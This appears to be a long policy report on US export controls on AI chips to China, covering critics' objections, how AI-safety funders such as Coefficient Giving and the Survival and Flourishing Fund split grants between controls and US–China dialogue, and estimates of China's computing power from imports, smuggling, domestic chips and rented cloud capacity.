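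Containment also limits what the two sides can share. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that giving Chinese developers better safety techniques, or "seatbelts and brakes", could help them move faster, because people are more willing to use a system for important work if they can control it. American officials once withheld locks for nuclear weapons from Pakistan because they feared that safer weapons would encourage it to keep them closer to launch. A government that wants to slow China down has to consider whether each safety technique it might offer would have a similar effect.

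### The label "AI safety"

Zilan Qian, a programme associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, objects to calling export controls a safety measure. According to *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, her essay "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'" describes American researchers who have shown Chinese colleagues their work on the controls or assumed that those colleagues supported the controls. Qian asks why anyone would expect a person from China to help with such research.

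American supporters of export controls seem to reason that everyone should want the controls because they are part of AI safety, which protects everyone. But if AI safety includes denying chips to Chinese companies, a Chinese researcher may conclude that it is partly an American campaign against China. That researcher may then also distrust an invitation to work together on preventing AI-made bioweapons. Qian argues more generally in *Bridge or Border* that making scientists choose between the two countries leaves the world less able to withstand shared threats.

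Some Chinese scholars have this suspicion. Xiao writes that American talk of safety has increasingly merged with talk of national security, and warns that security arguments could become "tools of exclusion". Her article is mostly about distillation, which Chinese developers have an interest in defending, but she works at the kind of institution where Western safety organisations look for partners.

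AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) offers contrary evidence. Its author collected 61 articles and posts from mainland China about four Western essays on advanced AI, and 85 percent took no position for or against. One of the essays was by Amodei, among the best-known supporters of chip controls. A popular Chinese account summarised it faithfully and called him "gentle and elegant".

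But most Chinese readers saw an edited version of the argument. Competition between the United States and China was central to all four essays, but only 43 percent of the sources mentioned it. For Amodei's essay, the figure was 18 percent. One financial news service translated nearly all of it but left out the paragraph that named the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. The study shows that Chinese readers take Western ideas about AI risk seriously when the geopolitics has been removed. That fits Qian's advice to keep AI risk and geopolitics separate at least as well as it fits the view that the label does no harm.

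*Export Controls Are AI Safety* agrees with all of Qian's practical advice but argues that the controls reduce catastrophic risk whether or not Chinese researchers like them. If that is true, they would reduce it just as much under another name. Supporters would therefore lose little by accepting her objection, but they might not gain much either, because Chinese colleagues can see which organisations work on the controls and who funds them. The Cairo Review essay points out, for example, that Open Philanthropy was a major donor to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank whose former staff helped shape Biden's controls.

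### Allies who want dominance

Safety advocates who support the controls end up working alongside people who want the United States to win the AI race and see no reason to slow down. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* acknowledges that supporters of the controls include China hawks and protectionists. Critics fear that safety organisations lend these allies credibility, and that the allies then use the same argument about a race to oppose safety rules.

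Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used the race with China to argue for export controls and military partnerships, and also for weaker regulation. It quotes an essay against safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese dominance. Graylin and Rosenwasser challenge the underlying claim that America cannot regulate AI because China won't. China requires developers to pass a security assessment before they offer a model to the public, and more than 700 generative models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025.

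The alliances over chips are more mixed than this objection suggests. Sacks and Lutnick both speak of American dominance, but they wanted looser controls. A safety organisation that began opposing controls to avoid siding with China hawks would be siding with Nvidia instead.

The objection is hardest to answer when it concerns how a lead would be used. Safety-minded supporters of the controls want to use it to proceed more cautiously, but McGuire told Mallaby that being further ahead is better "no matter how far ahead we are". Someone who holds that view has no reason ever to give up any of the lead for the sake of caution, and has some reason to resist people who would.

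A recent episode shows how a security tool can differ from a safety tool. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that on 12 June 2026, BIS ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because someone might have found a way around their cyber safeguards. Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The government later reversed the decision on Fable 5.

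That month Amodei had endorsed giving the government power to block unsafe releases, so the order partly resembled what many safety advocates want. But it restricted access by nationality, so an American criminal could have kept using the models while many of Anthropic's own engineers could not. Foreign-born staff make up as much as 70 percent of technical employees at leading laboratories.

### What the critics would do instead

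The London think tank Chatham House belongs only partly among these critics. Its *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that controls on chips alone will largely fail to slow China, because of smuggling and because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. It does not argue that controls cause a race or damage trust, and it calls on governments to add further restrictions.

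| Critic | What should happen to the chip controls |
|---|---|
| alesziegler | Ease them now, negotiate, and restore them only if China refuses a deal |
| Mallaby | Keep them for the moment, but offer to loosen or remove them for a safety agreement |
| The Cairo Review | Loosen those on chips for running models, as a way to build confidence |
| Graylin | Narrow them to military uses and threats such as cyber, biological and nuclear attacks |
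| Graylin and Rosenwasser | No explicit demand; they oppose extending such controls to AI models |
| Chatham House | Keep them and add limits on training, model use and cloud access |
| Xiao | No explicit demand; she wants a balance between security and openness |
| Zilan Qian | Stop calling them AI safety |

None of these critics asks the United States to scrap all its chip controls at once. The forum author comes closest, and wants any future controls tied openly to China's refusal to negotiate, as sanctions on Russia are tied to its war in Ukraine, so that China would know how to end them. China cannot end the existing controls this way, because BIS justified them as a response to China's military modernisation, which China will not give up.

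BIS restricted civilian buyers because the Chinese army could use models that civilian companies train on American chips. Graylin does not explain how the narrower rules he proposes would prevent this.

The critics also disagree about what an agreement should contain. Mallaby wants both governments to review powerful models before release and to stop developers from publishing the weights. He argues that other countries would have to go along because none has an independent supply of AI technology. The Cairo Review essay proposes that the whole industry publish its weights, so that each side can see what the other has built. Such a deal would spread the models that Mallaby most wants to keep out of criminals' hands.

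Mallaby's plan works only if the controls are still in place when negotiations begin. His position is close to that of supporters who value the controls as leverage, except that he would start bargaining with them now.

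## What safety-focused funders have paid for and where they differ

Some donors have paid for work on both sides of this dispute. Jaan Tallinn has supported both the Oxford China Policy Lab, where Zilan Qian works, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that wants to make chips harder to smuggle. No major safety-focused funder appears to have taken an institutional position against the chip controls. They differ in which work they fund, and their staff and grantees express different views when speaking for themselves.

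A grant for a named project shows that the funder wanted that project, but a grant for an organisation's general running costs is much weaker evidence of what the funder thinks. A think tank with dozens of researchers will publish some things its donors disagree with.

### The size of the funders

Manifund, a website through which donors make small public grants, keeps a guide to the field. These are the estimates for some of the largest funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026):

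| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million |

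Some money may appear in the table twice, because these organisations also fund one another. Even so, Coefficient Giving expects to give more in 2026 than the other six combined.

Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2025 is lower than Manifund's. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Manifund got its figure by adding up two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general.

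The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its AI grants by 1 November 2026, so outsiders could not tell whether any concerned chips.

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient's September 2026 post about its plans does not mention chip controls or China. The largest AI grants it describes are for research. Coefficient gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation working on alignment; more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical laboratory; and $68 million to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

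Coefficient's clearest grant on the controls is much smaller. In 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it listed $240,597 for the Institute for Security and Technology's "AI Chip Export Control Initiative", less than a thousandth of the $351 million it committed that year.

The Institute for Security and Technology's project, funded by Open Philanthropy, takes the export controls as given and tries to make them work. *IST Launching AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy* (2025) describes plans to investigate why companies fail to comply and to design a stronger enforcement programme involving several US agencies and allied governments. The institute justifies the project on grounds of national security and American competitiveness. Its announcement does not mention AI systems escaping human control, although that danger is central to Open Philanthropy's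 work on AI.

Critics could see this as safety money paying for arguments about rivalry with China. The institute also runs a programme to help the United States compete with China in biotechnology, quantum technology and energy. But it has also worked on the dangers of AI in nuclear command systems, and the grant paid for research on enforcing existing rules, which someone can support without wanting new ones.

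Coefficient has probably spent far more on organisations that study chips among other subjects. It helped to found Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose researchers collected much of the evidence about the Chinese military's requests for Nvidia chips. (Whether the grant helped to bring about the 2022 rules is a separate question.)

Coefficient has also supported RAND, where some researchers work on export controls and others have studied which safety techniques the United States could share with China. A grant to RAND as a whole is therefore weak evidence of which work a donor prefers.

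The same list shows $2,995,207 in general support for GovAI in February 2025. Open Philanthropy also gave $5.4 million to an AI governance programme at the University of Oxford. None of this money was labelled for work on chips.

Coefficient recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, which is another sign of its direction. Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress, the think tank that published the papers warning about selling the H20 and H200 to China. Coefficient would be unlikely to hire him if it objected to the controls. But the hire does not commit Coefficient to the institute's positions, and the institute worked on many subjects besides chips.

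Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Coefficient makes grants on AI governance and policy, has given the most direct opinion of anyone there. In a 2024 forum post, he argued that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks comes from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. He wrote that this progress "arguably" includes the export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. His other examples were the network of government AI safety institutes, the draft code of practice for the European Union's AI Act, companies' own safety policies and some technical research.

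Muehlhauser said he was giving his personal view and that no single institutional view existed. He has thought since 2010, based on his own reading of the arguments, that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone, though he is less certain when he takes other people's opinions into account. His support for the controls therefore fits the safety argument better than the argument for American dominance.

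Muehlhauser made the remark in passing, as an example in an argument about tactics. It shows that he considers the controls a gain for safety, but he did not explain how they reduce risk or weigh that gain against their effect on relations with China.

Individual grantmakers at Coefficient have a lot of discretion. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Muehlhauser has also written that even the AI staff often disagree about which grants are good enough, and that they have never settled these disagreements by majority vote. A single grantmaker who strongly favours or dislikes chip controls can therefore affect what Coefficient funds without any change in its stated policy.

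### What Good Ventures will not fund

Coefficient recommends grants, but Good Ventures and other donors supply the money. If Good Ventures does not want to pay for something, Coefficient has to find another donor or drop it.

In late 2024 Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy it did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said the boundaries were fuzzy and might change. He also rejected a claim that Good Ventures avoided any policy work even slightly right of centre.

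The limit could affect chip policy because many of the controls' most active supporters, such as Senator Jim Banks and the Heritage Foundation, are conservative. A donor that avoids some conservative advocacy may find it harder to help the people with the most influence over a Republican administration.

Muehlhauser thought the practical effect was small. He said Open Philanthropy regularly recommended right-of-centre projects to other donors, who had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions. He thought good proposals were scarcer than funding, since his team had searched for years and found only a few.

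A critic in the same discussion replied that Good Ventures supplied at least 95 percent of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, so its preferences would discourage people from starting conservative groups. Muehlhauser denied the figure for both the whole organisation and his own team. But the critic's point about incentives does not depend on the exact number. If founders expect the largest funder to turn them down, few will apply, and the funder will see a shortage of proposals.

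Good Ventures funds work that reaches Republicans. Muehlhauser gave the example of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with technical expertise in Congress and government agencies. Horizon's fellows work for offices with many different views, so funding the institute is not the same as supporting chip controls.

Dustin Moskovitz has also begun to give through other organisations. In 2026 he supplied $29.03 million of the $63.13 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, and Tallinn supplied the rest. He also planned to give about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. Coefficient is recruiting more donors. Each of these changes makes Good Ventures' limits somewhat less important than in 2024.

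### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes each recommended grant with its amount, so its portfolio is easier to compare with the two sides of the dispute. These figures come from its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Tallinn was the only donor in both rounds.

| Recipient | 2024 | 2025 |
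|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $1,621,000 | $772,000 |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | none listed | $1,022,000 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $518,000 | $777,000 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $183,000 | $572,000 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | $219,000 | $719,000 |
| Safe AI Forum | $580,000 | none listed |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | $364,000 | $400,000 |

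The Center for AI Safety Action Fund has the closest connection to the controls. Its recent work has focused on chip security, including location verification and more staff and money for BIS. Tallinn's money has reached the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank. Good Ventures has been more cautious in that part of politics.

The Safe AI Forum brings together Chinese and Western scientists to discuss AI risk, the Simon Institute works on international governance, and the Oxford China Policy Lab studies relations between China and the West. All these grants were for general support. Qian's objection to calling export controls "AI safety" is her own, and SFF did not pay her to make it.

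In 2024 SFF recommended more than seven times as much for the Action Fund as for the Oxford lab, but in 2025 the two amounts were almost equal. This does not necessarily mean that SFF shifted from controls towards dialogue, because RAND and the Foundation for American Innovation also received more in 2025, and the Safe AI Forum does not appear on that year's list. The amounts also depend on how much each organisation asked for and what other donors were giving.

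Part of the mixture comes from how SFF chooses grants. Twelve evaluators, called recommenders, estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant. Tallinn decides how much to rely on each recommender, and software uses these judgements to divide the money, after which he can make final adjustments. In 2025 six recommenders were in a main group, three in a group focused on freedom and three in one focused on fairness.

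In 2025, SFF's main group recommended $445,000 for the Action Fund and $351,000 for the Oxford lab, and its freedom group recommended about $230,000 for each. The final list was therefore not a compromise between one group that favoured controls and another that favoured dialogue. SFF publishes only each group's totals, so individual recommenders may still have disagreed.

Scott Alexander, who has defended the controls on safety grounds, was one of the main group's recommenders in 2024. That group was responsible for $1,508,000 of the Action Fund's $1,621,000. His own recommendations are not public, so his part in the decision is unknown.

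Tallinn has also published his priorities. According to Manifund, he wants to restrict AI through measures such as data-centre certification, speed limits, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches. He also wants to support "hardware-level AI controls", which are safeguards built into the chips or the machines around them. The list does not mention export controls. Unlike export controls, most of these measures would bind American developers as much as Chinese ones.

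Tallinn's support for inspections follows the same pattern. SFF has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI laboratories, and he will contribute at least $5 million. His grants are compatible with either supporting chip controls as one more restriction on AI or thinking they restrict the wrong thing, since they leave American companies free to continue developing AI.

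SFF's rules let it recommend grants to charities in any country except those the United States considers adversaries. It therefore cannot readily pay a Chinese organisation to take part in talks, and has to support dialogue through organisations in places such as Oxford and Singapore.

Since 2026 the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process has also asked outside organisations for advice on disputed grants. The fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) lists nine participants, including the Center for AI Safety, the Foundation for American Innovation and five that are anonymous. The participants reviewed 30 to 35 proposed grants and could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. The company does not have to follow their advice, although it at first wrongly said the panel could veto grants. The arrangement raises a question about conflicts of interest. The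 published description does not state whether any of the disputed grants concerned China or chips.

### Longview, Astralis and the rest

Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs several funds. In its account of 2025, it wrote that its public Emerging Challenges Fund had supported organisations facilitating discussions between the United States and China on AI and arms control. Its AI team also supported advocacy on US policy and work on "hardware-enabled mechanisms", which are features built into a chip that can limit or report how people use it. Such features, which include location verification, could help enforce the export controls.

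The fund that supported the arms-control discussions was small. It raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, made six grants that year and is now closing. Longview directed more than $50 million in total, much of it through private funds and personal advice. It sends reports on the private funds only to their donors, partly so that it can support confidential projects, so its public record doesn't reliably show how it divides its money between controls and diplomacy.

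The Astralis Foundation puts more emphasis on international cooperation than any other large funder in the field. It is a British nonprofit with a Swedish sister foundation, and it pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries. Its two main interests are AI governance in Europe and building AI safety expertise and international cooperation in Asia, including China. It accepts no money from governments, major AI companies or those companies' employees.

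In its first 18 months, Astralis gave more than $30 million to over 15 organisations. It raised or directed another $60 million in 2026 by August, and planned to reach about $100 million by December. Astralis, the funder most interested in cooperation, shares grantees with SFF, which has paid for work on chip security. Both support the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the Simon Institute.

Judging by its public description, Astralis has not taken a position against export controls. A European foundation has little influence over American rules, and it may see cooperation in Asia as a better use of its money. Some defenders of the controls also recommend such dialogue.

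The GTR AI Safety Fund, a newer fund with similar interests, lists international agreements and ways to verify them among its subjects. In September 2026, the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to it over three to seven years.

Other large donors are harder to place:

- Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give up to $100 million in 2026. It lists cooperation as a priority, but means cooperation between advanced AI systems, not between governments. It also works on AI misuse and the welfare of AI systems.
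- The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, listed eight grants worth $7.08 million for 2025. The largest were $2.3 million for the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment and $1.95 million for an international association for safe and ethical AI.
- Moskovitz has paid for many of the grants described here, but none of them amounts to a personal statement on export controls.

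A call for a pause does not reveal what someone thinks of chip controls, since people who want a pause disagree about them.

### Are the controls hawkish?

People in this community have argued about the controls more openly than the funders have. One such exchange took place on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2024, soon after a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project" to build AGI. In *Ben_West's Quick takes*, a series of short posts begun in 2021, West (2021) wrote that he used to find it self-important to worry that talking about AI's power might trigger an arms race. He had assumed that defence leaders would not listen to "some random internet charity nerds", but now they seemed to be listening.

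Michael Dickens, another forum member, replied that the commission had not listened closely enough. He thought the overwhelming majority of effective altruists working on AI safety saw arms races as bad and misaligned AI as the greater danger. Forum members then discussed whether supporters of the chip controls had helped create the rivalry they feared.

Oliver Habryka and a writer using the pseudonym Dicentra disagreed most directly. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, for which SFF recommended $513,500 in 2024 and $1,311,000 in 2025.

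Dicentra defended CSET, which by then had produced years of work on China. Dicentra recalled that CSET was known for trying to reduce tension, and that its early research showed China was less advanced in AI than many people in Washington believed. The people involved thought false fears were increasing the risk of an arms race. Some of them also supported export controls, which Dicentra thought had a more ambiguous effect.

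Habryka answered that the controls were "a pretty central example of hawkishness towards China". He said the main reason people gave for them was to beat China in developing AI. He added that nobody wants an arms race between equals, so the useful question is whether someone would prefer the United States to try to establish overwhelming dominance quickly, or to negotiate and avoid setting an example of racing. He thought many people favoured dominance, though he saw no consensus.

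He also acknowledged, as evidence against his view, that Helen Toner of CSET had written a good deal to counter hawkish ideas about China, and he was grateful for it. But at a recent AI security conference in Las Vegas, he had heard many people worried about extinction express very hawkish opinions.

Dicentra then described some supporters whom Habryka's two strategies leave out, who wanted overwhelming dominance over China but not by investing heavily in AI. They liked the controls partly because these would set China back without necessarily bringing the United States closer to AGI.

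Habryka and Dicentra agreed on more than their language suggests. Both thought that some supporters wanted a large American lead and that CSET had worked against exaggerated fears of China. But Habryka called any US attempt to achieve dominance hawkish, whatever the method, while Dicentra cared whether the method made AI develop faster.

Jake Sullivan called for the largest possible lead, which supports Habryka's reading of the motive. Dicentra's distinction is the safety argument for slowing only one side, and that argument holds as long as the unsold chips do not all go to American developers.

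Dickens argued that pushing for an arms race is a mistake even if there is only a 5 percent chance that alignment is hard. Habryka replied that people who want to beat China often consider an AI aligned with China's values about as bad as a catastrophic alignment failure. For them, a 5 percent risk from racing could be worth taking to avoid a larger risk of Chinese victory.

Suppose racing adds five percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe and removes ten points from the risk that China gets aligned superintelligence first. If the two outcomes are equally bad, racing is worthwhile. If China getting there first is only a tenth as bad, removing those ten points is equivalent to removing one point of catastrophic risk, so racing does five times as much harm as good. Dickens considered the outcomes very different, because China's values presumably include people being alive and having mostly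 good experiences. Habryka agreed.

This calculation also explains why people with similar estimates of AI risk can disagree about the controls. Those who greatly fear Chinese dominance will accept more rivalry to prevent it, while those who think any aligned AI is far better than a misaligned one will worry more about the rivalry's effect on safety.

Opinions may have changed over time. AGB, a forum member, recalled that arguments about the need to beat China had been much more common among effective altruists two to four years earlier. AGB cited an August 2022 essay in which Scott Alexander called China the biggest problem for any attempt to slow AI through American regulation. West said AGB's recollection did not match his own experience.

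None of the participants claimed to speak for a funder. Habryka's position became more important in July 2026, when he announced Lightcone Commons, a fund modelled on SFF's process. Tallinn offered it $10 million on condition that others matched him. Its fifteen confirmed evaluators include both Habryka, who called the controls hawkish, and Alexander, who has defended them.

### Why a funder may back both

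A funder can sensibly support both controls and dialogue even if it clearly prefers one. The first million dollars given to a neglected subject usually achieves more than the second, because it pays for the best people and projects. SFF applies this idea by asking recommenders how the value of each additional dollar falls as a grant grows.

A funder with $2 million might expect the first million spent on enforcing chip controls to do 10 units of good and the second to do 5. For dialogue with China, it might expect 8 units and then 4. Spending everything on controls would do 15 units of good, and spending everything on dialogue would do 12. Although the funder prefers controls, it would do the most good, 18 units, by giving $1 million to each.

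Work on export controls and dialogue with China can also support each other, since location verification could help monitor an agreement as well as stop smuggling. Longview supports both hardware-enabled mechanisms and arms-control talks, which fits this reasoning, although it has not said that this is why. A funder might also see controls as a way to get China to negotiate, and dialogue as a way to prepare for those negotiations.

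Uncertainty about timing is another reason. Coefficient has one team working on what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, while its other AI teams spread their work across a range of possible dates. If AI becomes dangerous within two years, there may be too little time to negotiate a treaty, and delaying China could look like a better use of money. If that takes fifteen years, scientific contacts made now could be valuable, and China might have its own supply of advanced chips by then.

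But the calculation changes if controls damage dialogue, as Qian and Mallaby argue. Suppose spending on controls halves the value of the dialogue grant, from 8 units to 4. Splitting the money then gives 14 units, and the funder would do better to spend it all on controls.

How much a funder should worry about harming talks with China depends on its influence. The US government will restrict chips whether or not a small foundation pays for research on smuggling, so that foundation's grant does little further harm. Coefficient is too large to assume the same about its own grants, especially now that it is expanding its policy work in Washington.

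## How much computing power the controls keep from China

The value of the chip controls depends first on how much computing power they keep out of China. By the end of 2025, Chinese companies could use computing power equivalent to roughly 2.8 million H100s, about a seventh of the world total. They had bought only a sixth of it legally from foreign companies and made, smuggled or rented the rest. China would probably have far more without the controls, but in 2026 its own government also kept out large numbers of American chips.

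### Four sources of chips

These totals come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a spring 2026 count. It converts each chip into "H100-equivalents" by dividing its 8-bit speed by that of an H100. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, and Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.77.

| Source | H100-equivalents, about the end of 2025 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
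| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2,842,000 | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total's range runs from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high ones. The four estimates are unlikely to all be far off in the same direction, so if each range is right, the total is somewhat more certain than the table suggests.

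Legal imports are the easiest to count, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales to investors. Chinese buyers got about 200,000 A100s before the first controls, then about 240,000 A800s and H800s, and finally almost 1.5 million H20s. Those H20s equal 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, but about 1.8 million in memory bandwidth, which matters more when a model generates answers. The 2023 controls therefore limited China's ability to train models much more than its ability to run them.

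Huawei made more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made total, and Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and Hygon made most of the rest. Sales figures for these companies are fairly reliable, but it is less clear how close their chips come to their advertised speed. Satellite images provide some outside evidence. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses pictures of cooling equipment and other data to estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia held 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

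Smuggling is much harder to measure. ChinaTalk estimated that 240,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2025 alone, then raised its estimate to 312,000 after American prosecutors announced one large case. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total at 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Using 660,000 in the table would raise China's total to about 3 million.

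Epoch AI estimated the same flow of smuggled chips from both ends. On the export side, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. Its central guess, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. The result depends heavily on that guess, since every 100 chips in the record would mean 125 smuggled if investigators find 80 percent of smuggled chips, but 1,000 if they find 10 percent.

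On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of black-market sellers by the chips each one sells. It assumed there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The method follows CNAS (2025). CNAS, a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese websites. The stock that sellers claimed to hold implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's two methods gave 530,000 and 700,000, which is close given how little data there was for either method.

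Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the largest American smuggling case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it.

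### Renting chips abroad

Remote access was the largest source in ChinaTalk's count and the least certain. The estimate starts from known data centres and adds an allowance for unreported deals. The known ones include a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and projects by Tencent and Alibaba elsewhere in South-East Asia. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would answer. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could increase China's computing power by more than 60 percent. ChinaTalk's figures, which also cover non-American data centres, imply an increase of 56 percent.

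These rented chips are often better than anything a Chinese company could legally import. ChinaTalk doubts that they are much use for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centre. One of its readers objected that this fraction-of-a-second delay hardly matters in training. That seems right, because the chips exchange results mainly with one another, inside the data centre. Chinese rules against sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle. The chips are also spread across many sites, which may be a bigger obstacle too because it makes them hard to combine for one run.

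Some Chinese companies may also have bought top chips outright for use abroad. David Feith blamed a gap in the rules in his June testimony to the Senate, *AI and the American Dream* (Feith 2026). When the Trump administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, it apparently also stopped enforcing an older ban that Biden officials had incorporated into it. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore could then buy servers full of Blackwell chips. On 31 May 2026, BIS stated that such sales need a licence.

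The November 2026 rule on remote access could shrink this source considerably, because the largest clusters are far above its limit.

### Checks on the total

The next day, ChinaTalk published another analyst's estimate, based on demand for Chinese AI models. The analyst calculated that training and running the models would take at least 558,000 H100-equivalents. Assuming that Chinese companies use 20 percent of their fleet's capacity on average, they would need 2.8 million, the same as the first estimate. The match depends on that assumption, since 30 percent would give 1.9 million and 10 percent would give 5.6 million.

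China had 1.59 million petaflops (thousands of trillions of operations per second) of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to a Chinese government speech that a ChinaTalk reader pointed out. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips physically in China, which excludes those rented abroad. If it is for 8-bit arithmetic, it equals only 800,000 H100s.

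Epoch AI estimates from customs data that about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72 percent in the United States. ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million is 9 percent of a world total of 20 million. It took that total and several other inputs from Epoch AI, so the two estimates are not fully independent. They still leave little doubt that the gap is large, though it is uncertain whether the United States has five times as much computing power as China or ten.

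### The chips Beijing kept out

Huawei is the only source of China's computing power with a good estimate for 2026. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* projects that it will make 1.5 million chips this year, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. That would nearly equal the computing power of all the AI chips Chinese companies had made by the end of 2025.

Legal imports could have grown almost as much, because the United States approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies. The first deliveries came only in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of those chips had to stay outside mainland China. By November several internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each.

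About another 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval to import them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That stockpile has more computing power than all the AI chips China had legally imported since 2020. The US had already allowed the export of these chips, so its controls didn't cause this part of China's shortage.

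Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter before it stopped shipping them. At $25,000 each, that would be at most 96,000 H200s. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, did not explain the halt or say whether sales would resume.

Chinese commentators disagree about whether China should buy American chips. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a camp that wants the best chips available and thinks China will otherwise be at a serious disadvantage to the United States. For now, the government has mostly sided with those who would rather depend on Huawei.

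The Institute for Progress estimated in December 2025 that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. If China bought as many H200s as it liked, that advantage would fall to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The range is wide because nobody knows how many H200s Chinese companies would buy, or how much American developers will use the fast 4-bit arithmetic that only newer chips offer.

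H200s would also stay useful for a long time. By IFP's count, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly known AI clusters still relied mainly on chips of the H200's generation in December 2025, and developers have usually kept training leading models on each generation of chips for about four years.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) took a calmer view at the time. It thought selling China millions of H200s would upend the AI race, but a slow trickle of exports would leave the American advantage largely intact. Exports did stay at a trickle, mostly because of Beijing, but a donor cannot count on Beijing continuing to limit them. If Chinese leaders decided they needed computing power more than independence, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong could cross the border within weeks.

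### Why the chip ratios disagree

Officials and analysts often summarize the gap as a ratio. Feith put the ratio between Nvidia's leading chips and Huawei's best at five to eight, and told senators that it could reach 17 by 2027. At a Council on Foreign Relations briefing in December 2025, *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*, McGuire said that the H200 was "six times better than the best chip available to China". The two ratios are oddly similar, since the H200 is older and weaker than the Nvidia chips Feith was comparing.

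McGuire seems to have been comparing the H200 with the H20, the best Nvidia chip that had been legal to sell to China. The H200 scores 6.7 times as high as the H20 under the American rules. But Huawei's Ascend 910C was already much faster than the H20 at arithmetic, and the H200 is only 1.3 times as fast as the 910C.

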